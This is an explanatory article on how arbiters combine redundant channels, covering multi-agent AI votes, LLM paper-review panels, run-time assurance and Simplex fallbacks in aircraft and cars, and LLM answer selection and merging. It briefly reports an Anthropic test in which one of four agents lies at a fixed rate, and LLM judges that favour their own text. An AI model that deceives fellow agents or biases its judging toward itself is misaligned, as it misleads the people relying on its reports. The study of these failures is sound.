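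Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four AI agents discussed a choice between two options, in situations such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Each of Anthropic's models took part in 400 episodes. Groups running the best model, Mythos 5, gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes. Groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option a majority, meaning at least three votes, 31% of the time.

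When Anthropic gave a single agent all the facts, the agent chose correctly in nearly 100% of episodes, so most groups lost accuracy because of how they shared and weighed information. More capable models did better, but even the best groups remained about 15 percentage points below a single agent with all the facts.

Suppose that in the pharmacy, only model C has access to the hospital's records, which show that the patient takes warfarin. Models A and B reason correctly from the data they have and approve the antibiotic, while C rejects it. A majority vote would approve the antibiotic, two to one. A better arbiter would collect the facts behind each verdict, give them all to every model, and run the models again before taking a vote. A and B would then probably no longer approve the antibiotic.

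This won't work if the additional fact is false. In a separate Anthropic test, an agent had to make decisions from the reports of four others, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Agents did badly there if they believed too much, whereas the hidden-profile groups did badly because they gave too little weight to a lone dissenter. Anthropic points out that making agents more or less trusting would improve one result and worsen the other. An arbiter can avoid part of this dilemma by checking the fact. In the warfarin case, it could look up the hospital record instead of deciding how much to trust model C.

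### Eight reviewers with the same gaps

Models from different developers can still overlook the same things. In a December 2026 study reported in Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Even together, the eight reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers had found. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

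When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. An arbiter that becomes more confident as agreement grows would therefore have gained confidence without becoming more accurate, at least as measured against the human ratings.

Wei and colleagues also tested AI adjudicators, a type of arbiter that reads a set of reviews and decides whether to accept the paper. When nine adjudicators read AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. In one case, the conference had rejected a paper that all nine accepted based on AI reviews, but most of them rejected it after reading the human reviews.

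Part of this difference is unsurprising, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews, and an adjudicator who read them had much of the same evidence. Conference decisions are also an unreliable measure of a paper's quality. In 2014, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently judge 166 papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Some of the unanimous AI verdicts may therefore have been better than the official ones.

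The omitted weaknesses are stronger evidence of a shared gap, although an AI system did the matching and the main measure gave the models no credit for valid problems that only they had noticed. If no review mentions a flaw, an adjudicator that reads only the reviews cannot consider it, and using nine adjudicators instead of one does not help. An adjudicator would have to read the paper to find the flaw.

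### Looking beyond the answers

An arbiter can do the same in other systems by examining the original case or obtaining evidence that its channels did not have. At Perpignan, the aircraft's speed was enough to reveal that sensors 1 and 2 were frozen. At a fixed angle of attack, lift is proportional to the square of the speed, so at 99 knots the wing would have produced only 53% of the lift it produced at 136 knots. The aircraft stayed almost level, which it could not have done after losing nearly half its lift, so its angle of attack must have risen.

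Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* describes this general approach of comparing a reading with what should be happening at that point in the flight. In a pilots' forum thread begun by Rocket3837 (2023), another user reports that newer A320 software does this for the angle of attack, comparing each sensor with the load on the aircraft, and can reject two sensors frozen at the same value. An anonymous post is weak evidence for what Airbus installed, but the method would address the weakness that both Airbus incidents exposed.

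Such a check does not need to be more accurate than the channels, as long as it fails in different cases. In the example with easy and hard prescriptions, all three models are wrong 5.5% of the time. A fourth model of the same kind would also be wrong in 82% of those cases, so it would object in only 18%. A check with the same overall error rate of 10%, but whose errors are unrelated to how hard the prescription is for the models, would object in 90% of those cases. It would also raise false alarms on about 8.5% of all prescriptions, objecting when all three models were right. That is 1.7 false alarms for each joint failure it caught.

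In the pharmacy, this check might involve searching the sales records for other drugs the patient has bought. If a clerk left warfarin off the patient's list, the sales records could reveal it. Asking the models to reconsider would not help, because they would still have the same list. If the records did not settle the matter, the arbiter could ask the doctor or request a clotting test.

An arbiter that seeks new evidence only when the models disagree will never do so when they all agree on a wrong answer. The pharmacy could instead require a search for every drug that can be dangerous in combination with others, even when the vote is unanimous.

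The pharmacy could also have someone check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts to estimate how often the models fail together on its own prescriptions. This takes many checks if such failures are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one unanimous verdict in 1,000 is wrong, the pharmacy would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors.

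## A checker that chooses between a primary and a fallback

A checker can decide which component is in control, as in a recovery block. A switch transfers control from a complex *primary* to a simpler *fallback* if letting the primary continue would be unsafe. The primary and the fallback are the channels, and the checker and the switch together form the arbiter. This arbiter doesn't count votes, so it also works for channels whose outputs rarely match, such as two programs that each plan a path around an obstacle.

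### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. Lui Sha then developed the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

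Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains this with an example. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program first and allow it only to rearrange the items, not add, change or delete them. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct even when the fast program is faulty.

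Sorting suits this design because it is much easier to check that a list is in order than to sort it. Commands to an aircraft are harder to check, since it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the aircraft would still be stable after carrying out the command. If the aircraft might become unstable, the system rejects the command. Otherwise it accepts the primary's command, even though the command may be incorrect.

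Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software is complex and performs well in many conditions. Its secondary software uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary software can handle.

Slides based on Sha's, University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, add an argument about cost. They assume that a program's reliability over time $t$ is

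$$R = e^{-kCt/E},$$

where $C$ is its complexity, $E$ is the effort spent on developing it, and $k$ is a constant. Suppose one program that gets the whole budget is 90% reliable. Three programs that each get a third of the budget are then only 73% reliable, and a perfect majority vote over them reaches just 82%. Now suppose that the primary gets 90% of the budget, and a fallback one tenth as complex gets the rest. The primary is 89% reliable and the fallback 90%, so if they fail independently and the checker is perfect, the system fails only 1.1% of the time.

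The formula is assumed rather than measured, and real checkers aren't perfect, but the formula shows why a fallback should do less than the primary. In the slides' example of power steering, a mechanical backup keeps the car steerable after a power failure but makes the wheel harder to turn.

### Calculating when to hand over

Engineers call the general approach *run-time assurance* because it controls risk while the system runs instead of relying only on proof beforehand. The primary can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then leveled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

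Such a system must act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule, from the smaller *safe set*, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time.

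The checker predicts the state $\phi(x)$ that the system will reach if the primary keeps control for one more step. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } \phi(x) \in C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C_S$ is the safe set, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the primary's command, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the fallback's command, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that the system carries out.

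Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at a constant speed $v$, and the fallback can only brake. The checker runs every $T$ seconds, the brakes take $t$ seconds to respond, and they then slow the car at a rate $b$. The fallback has to take over when the distance to the obstacle is less than

$$v(T + t) + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 meters per second (72 km/h), with $T$ = 0.1 s, $t$ = 0.2 s and $b$ = 8 m/s², this distance is 31 meters. If the road is wet and the car slows at only 5 m/s², it needs 46 meters. A checker that still uses the dry-road figure can hand over so late that the car hits the obstacle at 44 km/h. If the designer always assumes a wet road, the fallback takes control 15 meters too early whenever the road is dry.

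Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to avoid both errors. They calculate in advance which states a fallback can recover from under many conditions, and the checker uses the results that fit the current conditions. It can also choose among several fallbacks. They tested this on a wheeled robot whose primary had learned to drive by imitation. The checker took 0.028 milliseconds to decide on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

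The pharmacy could use a similar rule for urgent prescriptions. Suppose a patient needs insulin by 10 p.m., and a pharmacist takes up to an hour to review and fill the prescription. The language models can keep working on the case until 9 p.m., when the software has to call the pharmacist. But the pharmacy can't act on a model's decision to release a drug while that decision is in doubt, because no fallback can undo a dose the patient has taken.

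### A standard for run-time assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies this design to unmanned aircraft. It lets a builder use a primary that would be hard to certify in the usual way, such as one based on machine learning. Four certified components surround the primary: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and a recovery function, which is the fallback.

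The designer sets two limits. Crossing the inner one triggers the fallback, and crossing the outer one means the system has failed. The gap between them must leave the fallback enough time to work. The standard therefore requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

They also have to work out where the arrangement protects the aircraft. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehavior, and $D_{RF}$ is the set in which some fallback can keep the aircraft safe, the system may be used only in

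$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M.$$

For example, if a drone's monitor works above 50 meters and its fallback works below 300 meters, the primary may fly the drone only between those heights.

Several monitors may recommend different fallbacks, so the standard requires an "arbitrator", a second arbiter inside the first, to choose between them. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard and discussed a draft of it, concluded that researchers should study this choice in more detail.

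### Primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye, which develops self-driving systems, uses the same three roles to replace a majority vote. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's slides from a 2024 company event, points out that a car can take a majority vote on whether to brake but not on where its lane runs, because three systems may draw three slightly different lanes.

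In the *Primary–Guardian–Fallback* scheme, a primary and a fallback system each predict the lane, and a guardian checks only whether the primary's prediction is valid. The car uses that prediction if it passes the check and the fallback's if it doesn't.

For a yes-or-no decision, the scheme gives the same result as a two-out-of-three vote. In Mobileye's example, a camera is the primary, radar is the guardian, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is the fallback. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them.

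For other decisions, suppose that each of the three systems fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The guardian fails if it accepts a wrong prediction or rejects a correct one. The car then uses a wrong prediction in four cases:

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The guardian accepts the wrong prediction | $\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)$ |
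| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The car switches from one wrong prediction to another | $\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)$ |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The car gives up a correct prediction for a wrong one | $\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)$ |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The guardian accepts the wrong prediction | $\varepsilon^3$ |

Together these come to

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3 = 3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3,$$

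which is the failure rate of a two-out-of-three vote. Mobileye's slides state the result less exactly, as an error of order $\varepsilon^2$.

An error by the guardian matters only if one of the other systems is also wrong, so the guardian is not a single point of failure. But something still has to read its verdict and pass on the chosen prediction. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar design by Kopetz in which this "decision system" is a fourth subsystem, separate from the primary, the monitor and the fallback.

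Suppose this last step spoils the output with probability $\delta$, independently of the three systems. The overall failure rate is then

$$1 - (1-\delta)(1 - 3\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon^3) \approx \delta + 3\varepsilon^2.$$

At $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the three systems add only about 0.0003 to the failure rate, so a switch that fails once in 1,000 cases causes most of the failures, as would a majority voter of the same reliability. Better sensors would hardly help, since even perfect ones would leave a failure rate of 0.001.

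The calculation also depends on the two systems' errors being independent. Mobileye claims that separating its camera system from its lidar and radar system makes their errors more independent, so that multiplying their separate chances of missing an object gives the chance that both miss it. This is a company's claim about its own product, and the true chance would be higher if some objects are hard for every sensor to detect.

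### How safety standards rate the deciding component

Safety standards assign each component a level based on how dangerous its failure would be, and higher levels require more rigorous development and testing. For aircraft, Nagarajan and colleagues say that the monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the level that the primary's function requires, even if that is level A, the most demanding. The primary can stay uncertified because those three components contain its failures.

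The car safety standard, ISO 26262, has levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Components without a safety role need only ordinary quality management, or QM. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) describes a design with a QM path for comfortable driving and a simpler ASIL D path for safety.

ISO 26262 sometimes lets designers divide a requirement between redundant components, which it calls *decomposition*. For example, two ASIL B components can together meet an ASIL D requirement. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) says that the components have to be sufficiently independent and that each has to meet the original requirement by itself. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* reports that designs with a primary, a checker and a fallback make decomposition easier, but that sufficient independence is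 a key challenge.

BMW used the framework by Werling and colleagues for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Werling and colleagues could not use decomposition for the sensor channels because each channel sometimes misses an object and so does not meet the requirement by itself. In their example of a three-sensor braking system, every part therefore keeps the ASIL B of the overall requirement.

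Even when decomposition is possible, it doesn't relax the requirement for the component that joins the channels. Redundancy protects the car from a fault in one channel, but not from a fault in that component. Werling and colleagues' example allows one failure in 2 million encounters with a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. With a perfect voter, three independent sensor channels could meet this target even if each missed one such vehicle in about 2,450. The voter itself would have to fail less than once in 2 million encounters, because its failures count toward the same limit.

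IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sets numerical targets for a whole safety function, so the voter's failures count against the same target as those of the channels. For functions that act only on demand, its safety integrity level 3 corresponds to a failure rate between 0.01% and 0.1%. In the example with $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the three systems fail in 0.03% of cases, so they would meet this target with a perfect switch. A switch that fails in 0.1% of cases raises the total to 0.13%, which meets only level 2.

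However, Werling and colleagues note that nobody has a broadly accepted way to measure a failure rate like $\delta$ for software. Standards instead prescribe development methods that have worked in the past. In their example, Werling and colleagues assume that the safety checks, the braking voter and the arbiter are simple enough to work as specified. That is reasonable for a component that counts braking requests, but not for a neural network that judges whether a planned path is safe.

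### How the switch can fail

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the logic for handing over between redundant systems has its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect. One is a late handover, which happened on the wet road because the checker assumed stronger brakes than the car had. A slow fallback has the same effect. If the fallback in that example takes 1 second to start braking instead of 0.2 seconds, the handover has to happen 47 meters from the obstacle instead of 31, even on a dry road.

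Needless handovers can be dangerous too. Mobileye's earlier paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) warns that a car that brakes hard at high speed for an imaginary danger may be hit from behind. A fallback is also usually less capable than the primary, so switching to it reduces performance even when nothing else goes wrong.

To calculate this cost, let the primary be wrong with probability $p$ and the fallback with probability $q$. The guardian accepts a share $m$ of the primary's wrong outputs and rejects a share $r$ of its correct ones. If the fallback's errors are independent of the other two systems and the switch is perfect, the output is wrong with probability

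$$pm + p(1-m)q + (1-p)rq.$$

Suppose the primary is wrong 1% of the time, the checker misses 1% of those errors, and the fallback is wrong 10% of the time. If the checker rejects 1% of correct outputs, the system is wrong in 0.2% of cases. If it rejects 10% of them, the system is wrong in 1.1% of cases, which is worse than the primary alone.

A system may also switch back and forth between the primary and the fallback. The fallback moves the car away from danger, then the primary takes over again and makes the same mistake. ASTM tells designers to prevent this *chattering*, as well as harmful jumps in the output at each handover. For example, designers can return control to the primary only after the system has stayed well inside the safe limits for some time.

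A fallback that rarely runs can have a latent fault. Suppose the car needs its fallback once every 1,000 hours on average, and the fallback breaks down once every 10,000. If nobody tests it, the chance that it is already broken when the car first needs it is about 9%. Testing it every ten hours would reduce this to about 0.05%. A fallback that starts only when needed is particularly easy to neglect. If it runs all the time, engineers can compare its output with the primary's.

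Adding more fallbacks doesn't remove the problem, because the last one has no backup. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a simulated car that can continue its last planned maneuver, follow a prepared fail-safe path, or make an emergency stop. Software checks the first two options but not the emergency stop, because the car has no other option to switch to. In the simulations, the fallbacks prevented collisions even when a component gave unsafe commands.

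A checker that uses the same inputs as the primary may also miss the primary's errors. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares designs in which a second model of the car's surroundings checks the first. These designs can detect an error only if the second model doesn't make it at the same time. If the three systems in Mobileye's scheme are each wrong 1% of the time, the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.5% when the guardian accepts half of the primary's wrong outputs because both rely on the same camera.

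The monitor and the fallback in the ASTM design also share an input, the input manager, so a fault there could both give the fallback bad data and cause the monitor to miss a danger. This is one reason the standard requires the input manager to be a certified component and to compare its data with known models of how the aircraft behaves.

### Learned and classical software in one vehicle

Carmakers could use the same design to combine two kinds of driving software. A *learned* stack uses neural networks trained on driving data, while a *classical* one follows rules and calculations that engineers wrote. The learned stack is a natural candidate for the primary because it may cope better with unusual traffic, and the classical one for the fallback because it is easier to verify.

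BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a released system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, has a similar arbiter. According to Werling and colleagues, who include a BMW engineer, a "comfort channel" normally drives the car using all the sensors together, while separate safety checks each use a single type of sensor. If the car fails at least two of these checks, the arbiter switches to a safe fallback path.

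This arbiter combines a vote with a switch. One faulty sensor can't force a handover by itself, but two sensors that miss the same obstacle can prevent a handover. The published description divides the system into comfort and safety, not into learned and classical software. Werling and colleagues say their framework distinguishes machine learning from other methods only where necessary.

They also show why carmakers find such designs attractive. In an invented test with 1,000 pedestrians, three sensors miss none, one and two of them. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the sensors' failure rates at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. A two-out-of-three vote then fails with probability

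$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.000011.$$

Without this calculation, it would take about 100,000 successful stops by the whole car to support the same estimate. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently and the voter never fails, so the 1,000 pedestrians provide no evidence about how often the voter fails.

Mobileye says it uses a learned stack in the opposite role. Its main system divides driving into separate steps, such as perception and planning, and uses neural networks alongside explicit calculations. An additional network converts camera images directly into driving commands. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe it as a redundant component that may fail relatively often, because they doubt that such a network can be reliable enough by itself.

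*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a research design that comes closer to a true split. The car has several AI models for perception and a separate fallback path without AI. A monitor looks for inconsistencies, and a voter excludes models that disagree with the rest. If the AI path as a whole is no longer reliable, the car can switch to the fallback. The design therefore needs two decisions, one about which AI models to trust and one about whether to trust any of them. The second decision has to use evidence from outside the AI path, since all the models may share an error.

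## Language models that merge or select other models' answers

A language model acting as arbiter can read several long answers, compare their reasoning, and pass on the best one or write a new one, whereas a checker in a car can only choose between a primary and a fallback. If the model does this well, the system can outperform its best channel, which is the strongest argument for having an arbiter.

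### What each method discards

In a *vote over sampled answers*, a program asks one model the same question several times, or asks several models once each. It extracts the final answer from each reply, counts how many match, and returns the most common one. It discards everything else, including the reasoning behind less common answers.

In *judge selection*, a language model reads the question and the candidate answers and picks one answer. It can score each answer separately, compare them in pairs, or compare them all in one prompt, as *GenSelect* (2025) proposes. If there are more than 16 answers, *GenSelect* uses a knockout tournament. A tournament with 64 answers takes two rounds in groups of 16, or six rounds in pairs. Suppose only one answer is correct, and the judge recognizes it 95% of the time in each round. The correct answer survives two rounds 90% of the time, but six rounds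 only 74% of the time.

A judge reads the models' reasons but forwards only one answer. If it picks model A's approval in the warfarin case, the pharmacist never learns of model C's objection.

Merging became popular through *Mixture-of-Agents*, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, describe as a series of layers:

1. Several models, the *proposers*, answer the question independently.
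2. A program puts their answers into a prompt with the original question. The prompt warns that some answers may be wrong and asks for one better reply instead of a copy.
3. Each model in the next layer writes a new answer from this prompt. This step can repeat.
4. In the last layer, a single model writes the final answer.

Their main version used six open models in three layers. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a system's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. The main version won 65.1% of these comparisons, while GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, won 57.5%.

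A merging model can use the best parts of every draft, but it can also hide a disagreement. It might combine the three replies about warfarin into "approve, and watch for bleeding", which sounds like a consensus. The pharmacist can't tell that one model refused, or whether the advice about bleeding came from a draft or from the merging model. With several layers, a point that one layer omits is lost unless a later model produces it again. *VeriMoA* (2025), which applies the method to chip design, warns that good solutions can get lost between layers in this way.

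*Habermolt* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a system where AI agents represent people's opinions in a debate. The consensus statement was most actionable when one model read all the opinions and wrote it, and most representative when the agents ranked candidate statements and a voting rule chose the winner.

Developers can reduce the loss by recording what the arbiter does with each draft. In Standard Council, three models answer a research question, and the arbiter saves its decisions about what to use and what to qualify before it writes the final text. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) reports that Standard Council scored 1.87 points higher than direct merging, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 3.48. Keeping a record therefore didn't make the answers worse, and it lets a person see what happened to a dissenting draft.

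### One arbiter for 45 bug hunters

In August 2026, Anthropic described a larger system with an AI arbiter. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum. A separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

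A swarm running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Independent agents running the same model found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the independent agents used about 310,000. However, roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had to look. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so each method found flaws that the other missed.

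This comparison doesn't isolate the arbiter's contribution, because the swarm also had a forum and could choose where to search. Bug hunting suits an arbiter because the arbiter can often test a reported flaw by running the program. Wrongly accepting a report wastes some of a programmer's time, while wrongly rejecting one leaves the flaw in the software, where an attacker may find it later.

### Whether to mix different models

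Wang and colleagues found that merging six drafts from different models gave better answers than merging six from one model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Their method, *Self-MoA*, gave the same merging model six drafts from the strongest proposer. On AlpacaEval 2.0 it won 65.7% of comparisons, while the mixed team won 59.1% and the strongest proposer without merging won 53.1%. Li, Lin and colleagues suspect that Wang and colleagues had taken their six single-model drafts from a weaker model.

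Mixing models produces more varied drafts, but usually worse ones on average. Li and colleagues studied about 70 sets of drafts on each of three tests and found that quality affected the merged answer more than variety did. Mixing helped mainly when the models were about equally good. When they added a second model after merging 30 drafts from one model, accuracy rose by about two points if the second model was equally good and fell by more than 1.5 points if it was five points weaker.

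Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the arbiter determines whether mixing helps. Suppose that every answer has a quality between 0 and 1. Let $M$ be the average quality of the team's answers, and let $O$, the *oracle*, be the average quality of the best answer to each question. If the answers that a selector picks have average quality $Q$, its *selector quality* is

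$$s = \frac{Q - M}{O - M}.$$

A selector that picks at random has $s = 0$, and one that always picks the best answer has $s = 1$. If the best single model has average quality $B$, a mixed team beats it only when $s$ is greater than

$$s^* = \frac{B - M}{O - M}.$$

Suppose three models have average qualities of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.64, so that $M$ is 0.72. They do well on different questions, and the best of their three answers averages 0.90. The threshold is then

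$$s^* = \frac{0.80 - 0.72}{0.90 - 0.72} \approx 0.44.$$

A selector with $s = 0.7$ scores 0.846, which beats the best model. One with $s = 0.3$ scores 0.774, so the developer would do better using the best model alone. Maryanskyy and colleagues call this the *selection bottleneck*.

When answers are either right or wrong, $O$ is the ceiling $1 - \beta$. If three independent models are each right 90% of the time, $B$ equals $M$ and the threshold is zero, so any selector that beats chance is an improvement. A perfect majority voter has an $s$ of about 0.73 here.

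The formula for $s^*$ follows directly from the definition of $s$, but the theory also assumes, more questionably, that several answers from one model are so alike that a selector gains nothing by choosing among them. Some evidence for this comes from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which 18 of 30 agents running the same model gave a branch of their code the same name. But *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that when OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 134 mathematics problems and then ranked them in pairs, choosing the winner raised accuracy by 17%.

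### The selection experiment

To test the theory, Maryanskyy and colleagues ran five arrangements on 42 tasks, six in each of seven categories such as coding, ethics and summarization. Most used a strong mixed team of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three other models, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, judged each arrangement's output against the best answer from a run that used only Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the two were equally good.

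| Team | Arbiter | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini and the weaker Claude Haiku | Judges select | 0.929 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini | Judges select | 0.810 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges select | 0.512 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini | Majority vote | 0.496 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini | Sonnet merges | 0.179 |

Selection beat merging on all 42 tasks. Maryanskyy and colleagues had estimated the threshold $s^*$ at 0.57, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.65, from a pilot with eight tasks. They place judge selection above the threshold, voting at or below it, and merging far below it.

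The voting result probably doesn't apply to the pharmacy's yes-or-no verdicts. Most of the 42 tasks asked for long answers, such as stories or policy analyses, which rarely match closely enough to count as votes for the same answer.

### Judges that grade their own choices

The same judges selected and graded the answers, which can produce a high win rate even if selection doesn't improve quality. Suppose four answers are equally good, and a judge has a consistent but irrelevant preference, such as for bullet points. The judge picks its favorite of the first three and later compares it with the fourth. The favorite wins 75% of the time, because that is how often the answer the judge likes best of all four is among the first three. Three copies of Opus would show no such effect if their answers were nearly identical.

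Maryanskyy and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with three models that had not selected any answers. The mixed team with judge selection still did better than three copies of Opus, and selection still did better than merging, but the differences shrank by 53% to 67%. A reduction of that size would narrow the gap between selection and merging from 0.63 to between 0.21 and 0.30, and the gap between the mixed team and the copies of Opus from 0.30 to between 0.10 and 0.14.

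One of the new judges, GPT-4o-mini, declared a tie in 99.6% of comparisons, so Maryanskyy and colleagues relied on the other two. If a judge like this were used as a selector, it would return an answer every time, but its choice would be close to random.

Maryanskyy and colleagues cite earlier studies that found other biases. Language models used as judges tend to favor longer answers, answers in certain positions, and text they wrote themselves. The experiment showed the answers in random order and used no model as both agent and judge, but two of the judges came from the same developers as two of the agents. Their grades for the two main teams differed widely:

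| Judge | Mixed team | Three copies of Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.958 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.756 | 0.518 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.595 | 0.619 |

DeepSeek, the only judge unrelated to any agent, rated the copies of Opus slightly higher than the mixed team. Maryanskyy and colleagues write that DeepSeek shows the same qualitative pattern as the other judges, which is true for selection and merging (it gave the merged answers only 0.345) but not for the benefit of mixing models. The highest win rate in the experiment, for the team with Haiku, is also uncertain because the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and adding Haiku put a second Claude model on a team that a Claude model helped to judge.

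### How good the merging model has to be

A likely reason merging did so badly is that Sonnet is weaker than Opus, whose draft it had to improve. Sonnet also had only one attempt, whereas Mixture-of-Agents can use several layers. Circular grading doesn't explain the result, because the judges selected nothing in that arrangement, and Sonnet gave its own merged answers only 0.234.

Wang and colleagues found that the quality of the final answer depends heavily on the merging model. When six models each merged drafts from the same six proposers, their win rates ranged from 41.5% to 61.3%. The best proposer scored 51.3% alone, and three of the six merging models scored lower than that. That proposer was mediocre at merging, with 52.9%, so a model that writes good drafts isn't necessarily a good arbiter.

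The experiments by Li and colleagues point the same way. They had a small general model, Qwen2-7B, merge six drafts at a time on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), reading code (CRUX) and mathematics (MATH):

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B alone | 66.2% | 36.3% | 53.8% |
| Best single model | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2-7B merges drafts from a mixed team (13 teams) | 65.4–68.9% | 37.0–47.0% | 61.2–67.6% |
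| Qwen2-7B merges drafts from the best model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

On the knowledge test, Qwen2-7B was the best of the three models, and 11 of the 13 mixed teams scored higher after merging than Qwen2-7B alone. On the other two tests, Qwen2-7B was much weaker than the best model, and every mixed team scored lower than the best model alone. In mathematics, merging by Qwen2-7B lowered the score even when all six drafts came from the best model. These tests have definite answers, so a judge's tastes can't explain the pattern.

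A capable model can do better by merging drafts than by selecting one. Wang and colleagues had the same model either pick one of the six drafts or merge them, and merging did clearly better. The merged answers also tended to resemble the better drafts most closely, so merging worked partly as selection. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites an earlier finding that merged answers are often little more than a copy of one draft, and argues that selection can work as well and is easier to train.

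Merging has a clearer advantage when each draft contains only part of the answer. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had a model research each question eight times, then gave a merging agent tools to search the records of all eight attempts, so that it could check a claim against the web page it came from. With GLM-4.7-Flash in both roles, a single attempt averaged 30.0 over six tests. The average rose to 39.0 when the program chose the attempt with the highest self-reported confidence, to 42.6 when the model merged only the final answers, and to 47.9 when the merging agent could search the records. Using the merging agent with search added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts.

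The arbiter's score depends heavily on what it can read. On difficult medical questions that need long answers, it scored 15.7 when it merged the final answers and 28.0 when it searched the full records. When it merged summaries of the records, it scored 7.4, which is lower than the score for a single attempt.

Lee and colleagues also had a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, merge eight attempts by GLM-4.7-Flash at each question. On one search test, MiniMax-M2.5 answered more questions correctly than even a perfect selector could have, since a selector can only be right when at least one of the attempts is. However, their selection methods relied on signals such as the model's confidence in its own answer, so the study doesn't show that merging beats a good independent judge.

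### Rescuing a correct minority

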